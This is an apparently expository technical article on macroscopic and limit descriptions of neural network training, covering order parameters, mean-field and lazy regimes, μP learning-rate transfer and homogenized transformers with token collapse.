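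The outputs from the two calculations differed by about 10⁻¹³, roughly the computer's rounding error. A comparison prediction that kept K fixed at its initial value became less accurate during the run because K was changing. The closed equations can therefore describe a network whose kernel changes. The theorem implies that the two calculations agree this closely, so the experiment confirms the algebra and the computer code but gives no evidence about networks that don't meet the theorem's conditions.

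One of these conditions is that no neuron switches on or off at a training point during the run. The experiment met this condition, since wx + b stayed away from zero for every neuron and every training input. When a neuron switches, it moves from one group to another, along with its values of a, w and b. The five averages don't contain these individual values, so we can't use the averages to predict when a neuron will switch or how much they will then jump.

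The equations also depend on the shape of the ReLU function, which is straight on each side of zero. Five averages are also enough for leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero slope on the negative side. Other functions made of straight pieces need eight. Wang and colleagues do not claim such a closure for smooth functions such as GELU, which many transformers use. The slope of a smooth function varies with wx + b, so differentiating the five averages produces averages of other functions.

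The number of groups can grow with the amount of data. For a single input variable, n training points allow up to 2n − 1 active groups, and hence up to 10n − 5 averages. This limit is 25 for three points and almost ten million for a million points. With more input variables, the number of possible groups grows far faster. For 10 input variables and 1,000 training points in general position, it is about 5 × 10²³, so nearly every neuron could be in a group of its own. Even with one input variable, describing a group that contains a single neuron takes five averages, although the neuron has only three parameters.

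### Comparing networks of different widths

The equations for the five averages are exact for any number of neurons, so they don't come from a limit. They are a coarse-graining but not a homogenization under the definition used for porous media. The third theorem of Wang and colleagues adds a limit by requiring that, as the network gets wider, the macrostate keep a fixed number of variables and its equations converge.

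Let z_m(t) be the macrostate of a network of width m, and z(t) the solution of the proposed limiting equations. Suppose the two initial states differ by δ_m and the two rules for their rates of change differ by at most ε_m. Then up to time T,

|z_m(t) − z(t)| ≤ e^(LT) (δ_m + Tε_m)

where L limits how much the rate of change can differ between nearby states. If δ_m and ε_m go to zero, so does the error.

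In the ReLU example, ε_m is zero because the equations are the same at every width. If the initial weights are independent and bounded, each initial average is taken over independent values, so its random error shrinks like 1/√m. The error in an average over a block of rock shrinks in the same way, with volume in place of width. Wang and colleagues tested six widths from 60 to 1,920 neurons, with 36 random starts for each. On logarithmic axes, the errors in the initial averages fell with a slope of about −0.49 and the largest output errors with a slope of about −0.50, close to the predicted −½. At a slope of −½, the error falls by a factor of about 5.7 from the smallest width to the largest.

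The factor e^(LT) makes the guarantee weak for long runs. If LT is 10, the bound is 22,000 times the initial error, and offsetting that factor would take almost 500 million times as many neurons. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### What fifteen averages leave out

The 15 averages determine the network's outputs at −1, 0 and 1 but not necessarily at other inputs, such as 0.5. The third theorem also limits how small an exact description of the whole function can be, because a smooth macrostate that determines a quantity must have at least as many variables as there are independent ways for that quantity to change.

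The graph of the ReLU network is a line with a bend for each neuron. If every w is positive, no two bends coincide, and every bend changes the slope, then we can vary each bend's position and change of slope independently. The function can therefore change in 2m independent ways, while the network has 3m parameters. An exact macrostate for the whole function needs at least two thirds as many variables as there are parameters, or 480 for the network in the experiment. The remaining third is redundant because multiplying a neuron's w and b by a positive number and dividing its a by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

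A macroscopic law can still be useful. Darcy's law doesn't give the water's velocity in every pore, and the people who use it rarely need that. For networks, though, we usually want to know the error on new data, which the 15 averages don't provide.

### Learning from a teacher network

An older approach uses random data to predict the error on new inputs. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla studied a student network that learns to imitate a fixed teacher network. Each network has one hidden layer and outputs the sum of its hidden neurons' outputs. Each input ξ is a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the student uses each example only once.

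Let wᵢ be the weights of the student's i-th neuron and vₙ those of the teacher's n-th neuron, each a list of d numbers. Saad and Solla keep only the overlaps between these lists:

Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ, Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·vₙ, Tₙₘ = vₙ·vₘ

The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the products. Physicists call such variables order parameters. The matrix T is fixed, so with three neurons in each network, 15 numbers change during training (6 in Q and 9 in R). If d is 1,000, these 15 numbers replace 3,000 weights.

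To see why the overlaps close, consider what a neuron computes from an input. The sums xᵢ = wᵢ·ξ and yₙ = vₙ·ξ add up many small random terms, so together they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their means are zero, and their variances and correlations are exactly the overlaps. The average of any function of these sums therefore depends only on Q, R and T. After each example, the weights wᵢ change by (η/d)δᵢξ, where δᵢ is the student's error multiplied by the slope of its i-th neuron. If α is the number of examples divided by d, the overlaps obey

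dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢⱼ/dα = η⟨δᵢxⱼ⟩ + η⟨δⱼxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδⱼ⟩

when d is large. The brackets now stand for averages over inputs. In a companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla write out these averages as explicit formulas for one smooth choice of σ.

This reduction is closer to homogenization than the ReLU example, because its equations emerge in a limit. As d grows, each example changes the weights less relative to the whole training run, and the randomness of individual examples averages out. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that over a fixed range of α, the expected error in the overlaps is at most a constant times 1/√d. They assumed fresh Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of hidden neurons and a bounded smooth σ, which excludes ReLU.

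Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, call a set of averages asymptotically closable if its equations close only as the dimension grows. They show that the limit also depends on how fast the learning rate shrinks. At a critical scaling, an extra term like the one in η² remains. If the learning rate shrinks faster, the averages follow gradient descent on the average loss. The critical size of obstacles in a fluid separated different macroscopic laws in a similar way.

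### What the order parameters predict

For three student and three teacher neurons, Saad and Solla found that the error falls quickly, stays on a plateau for a long time and then falls to zero. On the plateau, each student neuron resembles all three teacher neurons equally. Tiny differences in the initial overlaps then grow until each student neuron specializes in one teacher neuron. For a small learning rate, they calculated a plateau error of 0.0203 without fitting anything to the training curve. The length of the plateau depends on the size of the initial differences, so even with closed equations we need very precise initial averages to predict when the plateau will end.

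Goldt and colleagues used the equations for a less obvious prediction. They added noise of standard deviation s to the teacher's answers and gave the student E more neurons than the teacher, which has M. With only the first layer in training and a small learning rate, the final error is approximately

(s²η/2π)(E + M/√3)

If the teacher has four neurons, the theory predicts that a student with eight will end up with 2.7 times the error of a student with four, because the extra neurons pick up noise. Simulations with 784 inputs agreed. These order parameters therefore give a law's coefficients as well as its form, though only for artificial data.

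Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, proved that the same equations hold for non-Gaussian inputs if the entries are independent and have the same means and variances. The weights must be spread over many inputs so that the sums xᵢ are still nearly Gaussian. If the initial weights are concentrated on a few inputs, the equations can change. The small random fluctuations around a resting point of the equations also depend on other details of the data. Since these fluctuations can help a network leave a plateau, the timing of its escape may depend more on those details than the rest of the curve does.

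Reusing training examples causes a more serious problem, because the weights become correlated with them. *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* (Coolen and Saad, 2000) studies this for a training set whose size is proportional to the number of inputs. The weighted sums of the inputs are then no longer Gaussian, and the overlaps no longer determine their own evolution.

### When single neurons start to matter

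The number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the method is of little use for wide networks. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) simulated a student and a teacher with 200 neurons each and 50 inputs. The student had 10,000 weights, but there were 40,000 overlaps between student and teacher neurons alone.

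They let the width k grow in proportion to the number of inputs and kept only averages of powers of the overlaps:

Qₚ = (1/k) Σ (overlap)ᵖ

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons, with separate versions for student–teacher and student–student pairs. Early in training, the individual overlaps follow a Gaussian distribution, so Q₁ and Q₂ determine the averages of the higher powers. The equations for Q₁ close without further assumptions, but those for Q₂ close only if we assume the overlaps stay Gaussian. The derivation of Darcy's law did not need an added closure rule of this kind.

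In simulations, these equations predicted the loss accurately while the student learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. When σ was quadratic, they described the whole run. For ReLU, they worked only until the student's neurons began to specialize. Some overlaps then became much larger than the rest, and Zhou and colleagues found no small closed set of averages for that stage. Averages described sand similarly poorly just above the threshold for flow.

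They can still estimate when the closure will fail. Write σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, the standard polynomials for Gaussian variables, and let r be the lowest degree above two that appears. At a fixed learning rate, the number of training steps before specialization grows like

k^(1 + r/2) / (log k)^((r − 2)/2)

For ReLU, r is 4, so doubling both the width and the number of inputs from 280 to 560 multiplies the number of steps by about seven. Simulations with r from 3 to 6 and networks of up to 560 neurons and 560 inputs followed the predicted growth.

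## Averaging over neurons in very wide networks

A very wide network has too many overlaps between neurons to make a small macrostate from them. A better macrostate is the distribution of the neurons' weights, which records how many neurons have weights of each kind but not which neurons they are.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write the output of a network with m hidden neurons as an average:

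f(x) = (1/m) Σ φ(x; θᵢ), with φ(x; θ) = a σ(w·x + b)

(Song Mei is not the Mei of the fluid-dynamics notes.) Here θᵢ stands for all the weights of neuron i, so each neuron is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The order of the neurons makes no difference to the average. If ρ is the distribution of the points, then

f(x; ρ) = ∫ φ(x; θ) ρ(dθ)

To find out how training changes ρ, we start with one neuron. Let the loss be the average squared error. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the neuron at the velocity

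dθ/dt = −2∇Ψ(θ; ρ), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = ⟨(f(x; ρ) − y) φ(x; θ)⟩

where y is the target and the brackets stand for an average over the data. The neuron moves so as to correct the network's current error. The gradient for one neuron contains the factor 1/m, so the learning rate has to be proportional to m to produce this velocity. Neurons influence one another only through the total output f. Physicists call such a description mean-field, because each neuron responds to an average over all the others.

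Training neither adds nor removes neurons, and they can't jump. The share of neurons in a region of weight space therefore changes only when some of them cross its boundary, which gives

∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ))

where ∇ now means derivatives with respect to the weights. The right side depends only on ρ and the data, so ρ is a closed macrostate.

For a finite network this closure barely simplifies the problem, since ρ is just the list of neurons without their order. The equation becomes useful in the limit of large m, because the width doesn't appear in it and one solution describes every sufficiently wide network. Symmetry can simplify it further. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons with 40 inputs each to distinguish two clouds of random points that had the same centre but different spreads. Neither the data nor the initial weights favoured any direction, so a distribution over one variable,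 the length of a neuron's weight vector, could replace the 32,000 weights. The predicted lengths closely matched those in the trained network, although Mei and colleagues stress that such examples aren't realistic.

The loss is a convex function of ρ, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Training can still get stuck, because reaching a better distribution might require the neurons' parameters to jump.

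### How many neurons are enough

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, bound the error for a network that uses each example once. If the step size is h and each neuron has D weights, then up to time T the network's loss differs from the mean-field prediction by at most roughly

C e^(CT) (√(log m/m) + √(h(D + log m)))

with high probability. This version of the theorem keeps the output weights a fixed; if they are trained too, T³ replaces T in the exponent. The function σ must be bounded, which excludes ReLU.

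The 2018 paper required the number of neurons to be much larger than D, the number of weights per neuron. In the new bound, the number of neurons needed doesn't depend on D, but the step size must still be much smaller than 1/D. Like the bound of Wang and colleagues, the new bound weakens exponentially with training time.

### How the output factor decides the law

The factor 1/m in front of the sum is a choice. Suppose we replace it with a general factor s:

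f(x) = s Σ φ(x; θᵢ)

Let the initial weights be random, with mean zero and size about 1. A gradient step with learning rate η changes each neuron's weights by about ηs. This changes its contribution to the output by about ηs², and the contributions of all m neurons together by about ηms². For the output to change by about 1, the learning rate must be about 1/(ms²), so each neuron's weights change by about

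ηs = 1/(ms)

The two standard choices of s therefore give different results:

| | s = 1/√m | s = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√m |
| Learning rate | about 1 | about m |
| Change in one neuron's weights | about 1/√m | about 1 |
| Neural tangent kernel in the limit | frozen | changes during training |
| Macrostate | the outputs | the distribution of neurons |

With s = 1/√m, the output can change substantially while each neuron barely changes. Each neuron's initial contribution has size about 1/√m and a random sign, so the contributions mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. Training changes each contribution by only about 1/m, but these changes reinforce one another, so their total is also about 1.

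A wide version of the earlier two-weight network shows this exactly. Let f = s(a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ), with a target of 2. Half of the neurons start with weights (1, 1) and half with (1, −1), so the output starts at zero. Training brings the output to the target with either s = 1/√m or s = 1/m, but the weights change by different amounts. With s = 1/√m and 10,000 neurons, each weight changes by about 1 per cent, and the kernel grows by 0.02 per cent. With s = 1/m, the weights in the first half grow to 2.06 and those in the second half shrink to 0.49 in size, however many neurons there are. The kernel, multiplied by the learning rate, then rises from 2 to 4.47.

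When the weights barely move, the output is approximately a linear function of them, and the neural tangent kernel K keeps its initial value. For the loss ½|u − y|², the outputs u on the training data then follow

u(t) − y = e^(−Kt) (u(0) − y)

This is the closest counterpart to Darcy's law so far. The outputs form a closed macrostate, and K is a constant coefficient that we can calculate from the architecture and the data before training.

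Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this behaviour lazy training. They show that two-layer networks become lazy whenever ms goes to infinity with m, provided each neuron's initial contribution averages to zero. The factor 1/m is therefore critical. Researchers call training rich when the neurons move substantially, and they say the network learns features because its hidden neurons change how they respond to a given input.

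Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for deeper networks, covering every way of scaling the initial weights and learning rate by powers of the width. If the outputs stay bounded and change during training, the infinite network either learns features or has a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem applies to a fixed number of training steps and requires σ to be tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step for each weight.

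This sharp division exists only at infinite width. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes a continuous range of scalings in which the relative change of a hidden layer is about m^(r − ½), with r between 0 and ½. For r = ¼, the change is 10 per cent at a width of 10,000 and 3 per cent at a width of a million. The change vanishes in the limit for any r below ½, but a network of practical size with such an r can still learn features. Karkada also trained an image classifier with r outside this range, and training either diverged or became very slow, increasingly so at larger widths.

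### A comparison with obstacles in a fluid

Allaire's regimes for flow past obstacles depend on how the obstacles' radius compares with the critical size, much as the regimes for neurons depend on how the output factor compares with 1/m. The papers on networks don't draw this parallel.

The critical cases are also alike. Brinkman's law contains a constant σ* and approaches Darcy's law when σ* is small. At a network's critical scaling, we can likewise write s = α/m with a constant α. In their 2019 paper, Mei and colleagues show that the mean-field equation approaches the frozen-kernel law when α is large. If we measure time t so that the outputs change at a fixed rate, the neurons move at a rate proportional to 1/α, and the error of the frozen-kernel law is at most proportional to t²/α. The frozen-kernel law is therefore a good approximation early in training, and it remains one for longer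 when α is larger.

But the comparison fails on the other side of the critical value. Obstacles smaller than the critical size still lead to a usable law, the Stokes equations. But if s shrinks faster than 1/m and we raise the learning rate to keep the output changing, each neuron's change grows without limit and training becomes unstable. Obstacle size is also a property of the medium, while an engineer chooses the output factor.

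A more basic difference is that neurons have no positions. Every neuron interacts with every other through the network's output, so there is no small representative piece on which to solve a cell problem, and no ratio of two length scales. The limit depends on averaging over a large population, which makes the mean-field equation closer to the Boltzmann equation. Both describe how a distribution changes, but spheres in a gas have occasional strong collisions, while each neuron interacts weakly with all the others at once.

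### Which limit resembles trained networks

The same finite network can be lazy or rich, depending on how its output is scaled. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat's group with 200 student neurons, three teacher neurons and an output factor of α/200. With α = 0.1, the student neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher neurons. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

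Chizat and colleagues also varied the width in a similar task with 100 inputs. With a factor of 1/√m, the error on new data rose as the network got wider, while with 1/m it stayed close to zero.

They then tested whether laziness could explain the success of practical image classifiers, using the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. To make a network lazy, they multiplied its output by ten million and adjusted the loss to match. A widened VGG-11 network classified 89.7 per cent of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7 per cent after lazy training. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. The lazy networks classified only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent of their training images correctly, so part of this gap comes from slow optimization. Chizat and colleagues mention a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4 per cent, still well below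 the networks trained in the ordinary way.

These ordinary networks started with the usual random weights, which lead to the frozen-kernel limit as the width goes to infinity. At their actual widths, they were far from that limit. A correct limit theorem can therefore poorly describe the networks people use.

The rich limit does better. Yang and Hu computed it exactly for Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. They tested the lists with analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The scores of finite networks approached that of the rich limit as the networks got wider. In the frozen-kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states remained essentially random, because the hidden layers don't change and so training on one task can't improve them for another.

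### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

In a deep network, each layer needs its own scaling. Yang and Hu looked for a set of scalings that lets every layer's weights change as much as possible while keeping the outputs bounded as the width grows. They named it maximal update parameterization, or μP. In a two-layer network, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

The rule for a hidden layer can be derived for Adam, an optimizer that changes every weight by about the learning rate η, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. If a neuron has d inputs of size about 1, and its initial weights have size 1/√d and random signs, the weighted sum of its inputs has size about 1. Training changes the weights in line with the inputs, so the effects add up and change the sum by about ηd. To keep this change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/d. *Learning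 Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives the same rule. When the width increases from 256 to 4,096, the learning rate has to fall by a factor of 16.

If training at each base learning rate approaches a limit as the width grows, the best base rate should also approach a limit. Engineers could then find it on a small network and reuse it, with the width factor, on a large one. Simon and colleagues show such results from Greg Yang and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the width grew under the standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP.

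More recent tests mostly support this. *LpWM* (2026) applied μP to world models, which learn to predict their own internal representation of what happens next, and found that the learning rate transferred across widths most of the time. But *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reported clear instability when the learning rate was carried over to large networks that approximate particle physics calculations. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that the learning rate transferred in an architecture called nGPT only after a change to its scaling.

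Transfer across widths doesn't guarantee transfer to longer training. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that μP doesn't directly cover training on more data. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that μP helps mainly early in training, and that extending the benefit requires adjusting the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

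Successful transfer is also weak evidence for the particular theory behind μP. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) used a different optimizer to train GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found nearly the same best learning rate for all of them. One version worked even though it violated the assumptions usually needed for μP. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* describes a large 2024 study that questioned how closely weight changes line up with their inputs, and found another scaling that worked at least as well.

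Simon and colleagues point out that the theory concerns infinite width, so it doesn't fully explain why transfer works between networks of practical size. For that, the best learning rate must also converge quickly as the width grows. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* credits Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof of transfer, but only for networks without a nonlinear function σ.

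### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite versions of infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and compare it to solving a differential equation on a computer, where a finer grid reduces the error but requires more computation. Adding neurons or layers might work the same way. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

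In their version, finite size usually makes a network perform worse but saves data, memory and computation. They would consider the hypothesis false if someone showed that finite size brings a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way. This criterion concerns performance, not the accuracy of the limit, and a finite network could perform worse than its infinite counterpart and still behave too differently for the limit to predict much about it.

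The hypothesis also leaves open which infinite network a given finite one approximates. Width, depth and the amount of data can all grow, and Simon and colleagues note that the limit may depend on their ratios. For example, a network with unlimited parameters and a fixed training set can fit that set perfectly, so this limit can't reproduce the scaling laws for model size.

### Growing width and depth together

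Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, study joint limits for residual networks. Such a network keeps a running list of N numbers, and each of its L layers uses H hidden neurons to compute an update to the list. The limit depends on the ratio

N/(HL)

If this ratio goes to zero, the random differences between the layers' initial weights average out, and the list changes smoothly with depth. If it approaches a positive constant, some randomness remains. In many transformers, H is four times N, so the ratio is 1/(4L) and goes to zero as layers are added. Yet in standard GPT-2 models before training, Zhou and Bordelon found that the random updates contributed about a hundred times as much to the list as the input did. The smooth limit would therefore describe these models poorly at their actual size.

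For ordinary gradient descent and Adam, they predict that the error of the limit is of order

1/√N + 1/L + 1/√(HL)

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with N = q² and H = L = q, which keeps the ratio at 1 and should make the error proportional to 1/q. After one pass through the data, they plotted error against q on logarithmic axes for q between 22 and 80. The slopes were −0.95 for the outputs and −0.90 for a measure of the final list, close to the predicted −1. They measured these errors against the average of their largest networks, with q = 96, because they couldn't train an infinite one.

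In the limit, only the product HL matters, so merging two neighbouring layers into one layer of twice the width should make little difference in a large enough network. But among small language models with the same number of parameters trained on Shakespeare, the one with all its hidden neurons in a single wide block had the lowest training loss. A single block is the coarsest possible division in depth, so under the Discretization Hypothesis we would expect the opposite. One small dataset doesn't establish the general benefit that would refute the hypothesis, but this result shows that a network can perform better without being closer to the limit.

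## Averaging over layers and attention heads in transformers

The layers of a network come in a fixed order, unlike the neurons in a wide layer. In a network with L layers, each layer takes up a fraction 1/L of the total depth, which can serve as the scale ratio ε. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) use this ratio in *Homogenized Transformers* to derive a macroscopic law for transformers. Their method, which they call homogenization, fits the definition used for porous media because the layer-by-layer equations lead to a differential equation as the layers become thin compared with the whole network.

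### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A transformer's residual stream holds a vector of d numbers for each token, updated at each layer. Koubbi and colleagues rescale this vector to length 1 after every layer, so each token is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Depth acts as time, and the n tokens move over the sphere like interacting particles. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues had already developed this picture in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (2023) for networks with the same weights in every layer.

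In the new model, a layer with H attention heads moves token i to

xᵢ′ = N(xᵢ + (η/H) Σₕ Bₕ(xᵢ))

where N divides a vector by its length and η is now the step size of a layer, not a learning rate. The output of head h is

Bₕ(xᵢ) = Vₕ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xⱼ·Aₕxᵢ)

The number pᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, and these shares add up to 1 for each i. The matrix Aₕ determines which tokens attend to which, and Vₕ transforms the information they pass on. The inverse temperature β controls how selective the attention is. At β = 0 every token attends equally to all tokens, and at large β it attends almost only to the token with the highest score.

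The model has no blocks of neurons between the attention layers. Every token can attend to every other, whereas in most language models a token attends only to itself and earlier ones. The most important assumption is that each head in each layer has its own matrices, chosen independently at random from the same distribution.

### The average head and the random remainder

For given positions of the tokens, we can write the output of a head as

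Bₕ = b + ξₕ

Here b is the head's output averaged over its possible weights, and ξₕ is a remainder that averages to zero. If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, a layer adds ηb to each token, plus η/H times the sum of the remainders.

The remainders point in random directions and partly cancel. If each has a typical size σ, the sum of H remainders has a size of about σ√H, so the random step in one layer is about ησ/√H. The steps ηb add up to about ηL over L layers, provided b has a size of about 1. The random steps partly cancel again from layer to layer and add up to about

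ησ√(L/H)

The steady part of the motion is the drift, and the random part is the noise. The noise becomes Gaussian in the limit even when each layer has a single head, because it is a sum over many layers.

All tokens in a layer pass through the same heads, so they share the same noise, and two tokens in the same place receive the same push. Some earlier models gave each token independent noise, which would separate such tokens. Koubbi and colleagues stress that the noise must be shared for the limit to reproduce the correlations between the tokens' steps.

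The averaging is simpler here than in the layered wall, where the temperature gradient adjusts to each layer. A token hardly moves within one layer and can't adjust to that layer's weights, so the plain average b gives the right drift, and there is no cell problem to solve.

### Drift or noise

The macroscopic law depends on the square of the accumulated noise, which Koubbi and colleagues use to distinguish three limiting regimes:

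| Regime | η²σ²L/H | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic | goes to zero | drift only (an ordinary differential equation) |
| Diffusive | stays of order 1 | drift and noise (a stochastic differential equation) |
| Super-diffusive | grows without limit | noise dominates |

In the diffusive regime, each token obeys

dxᵢ = Pᵢ(b dt + √α dWᵢ) − (α/2) cᵢ xᵢ dt, with α = ησ²/H

The time t is η times the number of layers passed. Pᵢ removes the part of a step that points along xᵢ, and dWᵢ is the shared noise as it acts at xᵢ, scaled by σ. The last term comes from the rescaling, which removes the extra length of about δ²/2 that a sideways step of length δ adds to the token. Here cᵢ is the average squared size of the sideways noise.

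With η = 1/L, the drift adds up to about 1 and the noise to σ/√(LH), so the noise disappears in a deep network unless σ is large. Both remain only if the random part of a head's output is about √(LH) times its average part, which is 64 times in a network with 64 layers of 64 heads. The usual starting weights have an average of zero, so b vanishes and all the motion comes from the noise.

Koubbi and colleagues also bound the error of the limit. Let φ be any smooth function of the tokens' positions. The average of φ over the random weights differs between the network and the limit by at most

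C e^(CηL) η(ηL + 1) max(1, α)

The theorem compares averages over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee that the limit approximates the tokens in any single network. Its bound is useful only while ηL stays bounded, as it does for η = 1/L. A phase diagram in the paper marks larger steps, between about L^(−1/2) and L^(−1/3), as a region where the drift equation needs a correction of order η. But ηL grows with depth for these steps, so the exponential factor makes the bound useless over the full depth.

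Larger steps are safer when the weights are Gaussian with mean zero, because the exponent then contains αηL instead of ηL. With η = 1/√L and a fixed number of heads, the bound shrinks like 1/√L, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many layers.

### Why random layers make tokens alike

The case without drift leads to a macroscopic law with one variable. Suppose the entries of each Vₕ have variance 1/d and β is zero, so that every token attends equally to all the others. Every head then computes Vₕx̄, where x̄ is the average of all the tokens, and the layer adds the same random vector g to each token. The squared length of g is about

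|g|² = (η²/H) u, with u = |x̄|²

The number u is also the average of the similarity xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. The similarity is 1 if two tokens coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In a space of many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given token. Adding g to two tokens therefore raises both xᵢ·xⱼ and their squared lengths by |g|². After the rescaling, their similarity is

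(xᵢ·xⱼ + |g|²)/(1 + |g|²) ≈ xᵢ·xⱼ + |g|²(1 − xᵢ·xⱼ)

Averaging this over all pairs shows that u rises by (η²/H)u(1 − u) in each layer. If we measure depth after ℓ layers by the rescaled time τ = η²ℓ/H, the law is

du/dτ = u(1 − u)

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is

u(τ) = u(0)/(u(0) + (1 − u(0))e^(−τ))

If the average similarity starts at 0.1, it reaches 0.5 when e^(−τ) is 1/9, at τ = ln 9, or about 2.2, and 0.9 at twice that time. The tokens gradually become more alike, which researchers call representation collapse. The collapse comes from adding the same random vector to all the tokens. No individual head tends to pull them together, since its average output is zero.

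In this case the average similarity is a closed macrostate, and the architecture determines its rate, η²/H, without fitting. Koubbi and colleagues prove the law for β close to zero and tokens whose similarities all start positive. The error goes to zero as d grows, provided β also shrinks, for example like 1/√d. They illustrate the theorem with simulations of 200 tokens at β = 0.05 and 5,000 tokens at β = 0.001.

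At the last layer τ is η²L/H, so more heads slow the collapse. The outputs of independent heads partly cancel, which makes the shared random vector shorter. For 100 layers, η = 0.5 and an initial similarity of 0.1, the similarity rises to 0.72 with 8 heads (τ = 3.1) but only to 0.20 with 32 heads (τ = 0.78).

This benefit depends on dividing the sum over heads by H. If a layer divided it by √H instead, the random vector would have the same length for any number of heads, and the law would no longer depend on H. Smaller steps also help. With η = 1/√L, τ at the last layer is 1/H regardless of the network's depth.

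### Selective attention and slower collapse

For larger β, the average similarity alone is no longer enough. The similarities between all pairs of tokens still form a closed macrostate, meaning their present values determine the probabilities of their later ones. But 1,000 tokens have 499,500 pairwise similarities, and Koubbi and colleagues describe the equations for them as analytically intractable.

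They simplify the problem by starting with the same similarity γ for every pair, an arrangement called a simplex. In high dimensions the similarities stay nearly equal and follow

dγ/dτ = (1 − γ)(g + γ(1 − f))

From here on, g is a number. It measures how far two tokens attend to the same tokens, while f measures how concentrated one token's attention is. Both are averages over random weights, f of Σₖpᵢₖ² and g of Σₖpᵢₖpⱼₖ. With equal attention both are 1/n, and the equation reduces to the logistic law. When each token attends to only one other, f is close to 1 and g is typically about 1/n, so

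dγ/dτ ≈ (1 − γ)/n

With 1,000 tokens, the similarity now takes until τ = 588, instead of τ = 2.2, to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The tokens share little information, so the heads move them in different directions. A figure in the paper compares, in 128 dimensions, the simplex curves with those for networks that repeat the same weights. Similarity rises towards 1 in both, but at different rates.

The slow collapse is less certain than the logistic law. The error bound for the simplex contains a factor e^(Cτ), and C can grow in proportion to n times the variance of the attention scores. For a token to attend mainly to one of a thousand others, the scores have to differ by several units, so C could be in the thousands. The bound is then far too weak to confirm the slow rise at any practical dimension.

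Koubbi and colleagues prove slow motion in another setting, with infinitely many tokens spread over the whole sphere and β much larger than d², which for d = 1,000 means far above a million. The similarity of two tokens chosen at random barely changes until τ is comparable to d, then changes randomly. They also assume, without proof, that the tokens stay spread out.

Different arrangements of tokens can give the same average. For example, u is 0.5 if half the tokens sit at one point and half at another, at right angles to the first, and about 0.5 if every pair has similarity 0.5. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes tokens that form several clusters and stay in them for a long time before the clusters merge. In *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi let β grow with the number of tokens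 and found three phases. The tokens first collapse quickly onto a low-dimensional space, then gather into clusters, which finally merge one after another.

### How selective attention must be in a long context

The value of β that keeps attention selective depends on the number of tokens n. At a fixed β, a token that scores moderately higher than the rest still gets only about 1/n of the attention, because the attention is divided among so many tokens. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) connects this flattening to excessive clustering and finds a phase transition that depends on how fast β grows with n. In the paper's simplified model, the critical rate is log n.

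Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, obtain a different rate for one token that attends to n others placed at random on the sphere. A token at distance r from the attending one has its weight reduced by a factor e^(−βr²/2), so only tokens within a distance of about 1/√β matter. Their expected number is proportional to

n β^(−(d−1)/2)

and it stays of order 1 when β grows like n^(2/(d−1)). If β grows more slowly, attention spreads over more and more tokens. If it grows faster, all the attention goes to the nearest one. At the critical rate, a few of the nearest tokens keep substantial shares, and the sizes of these shares stay random in the limit.

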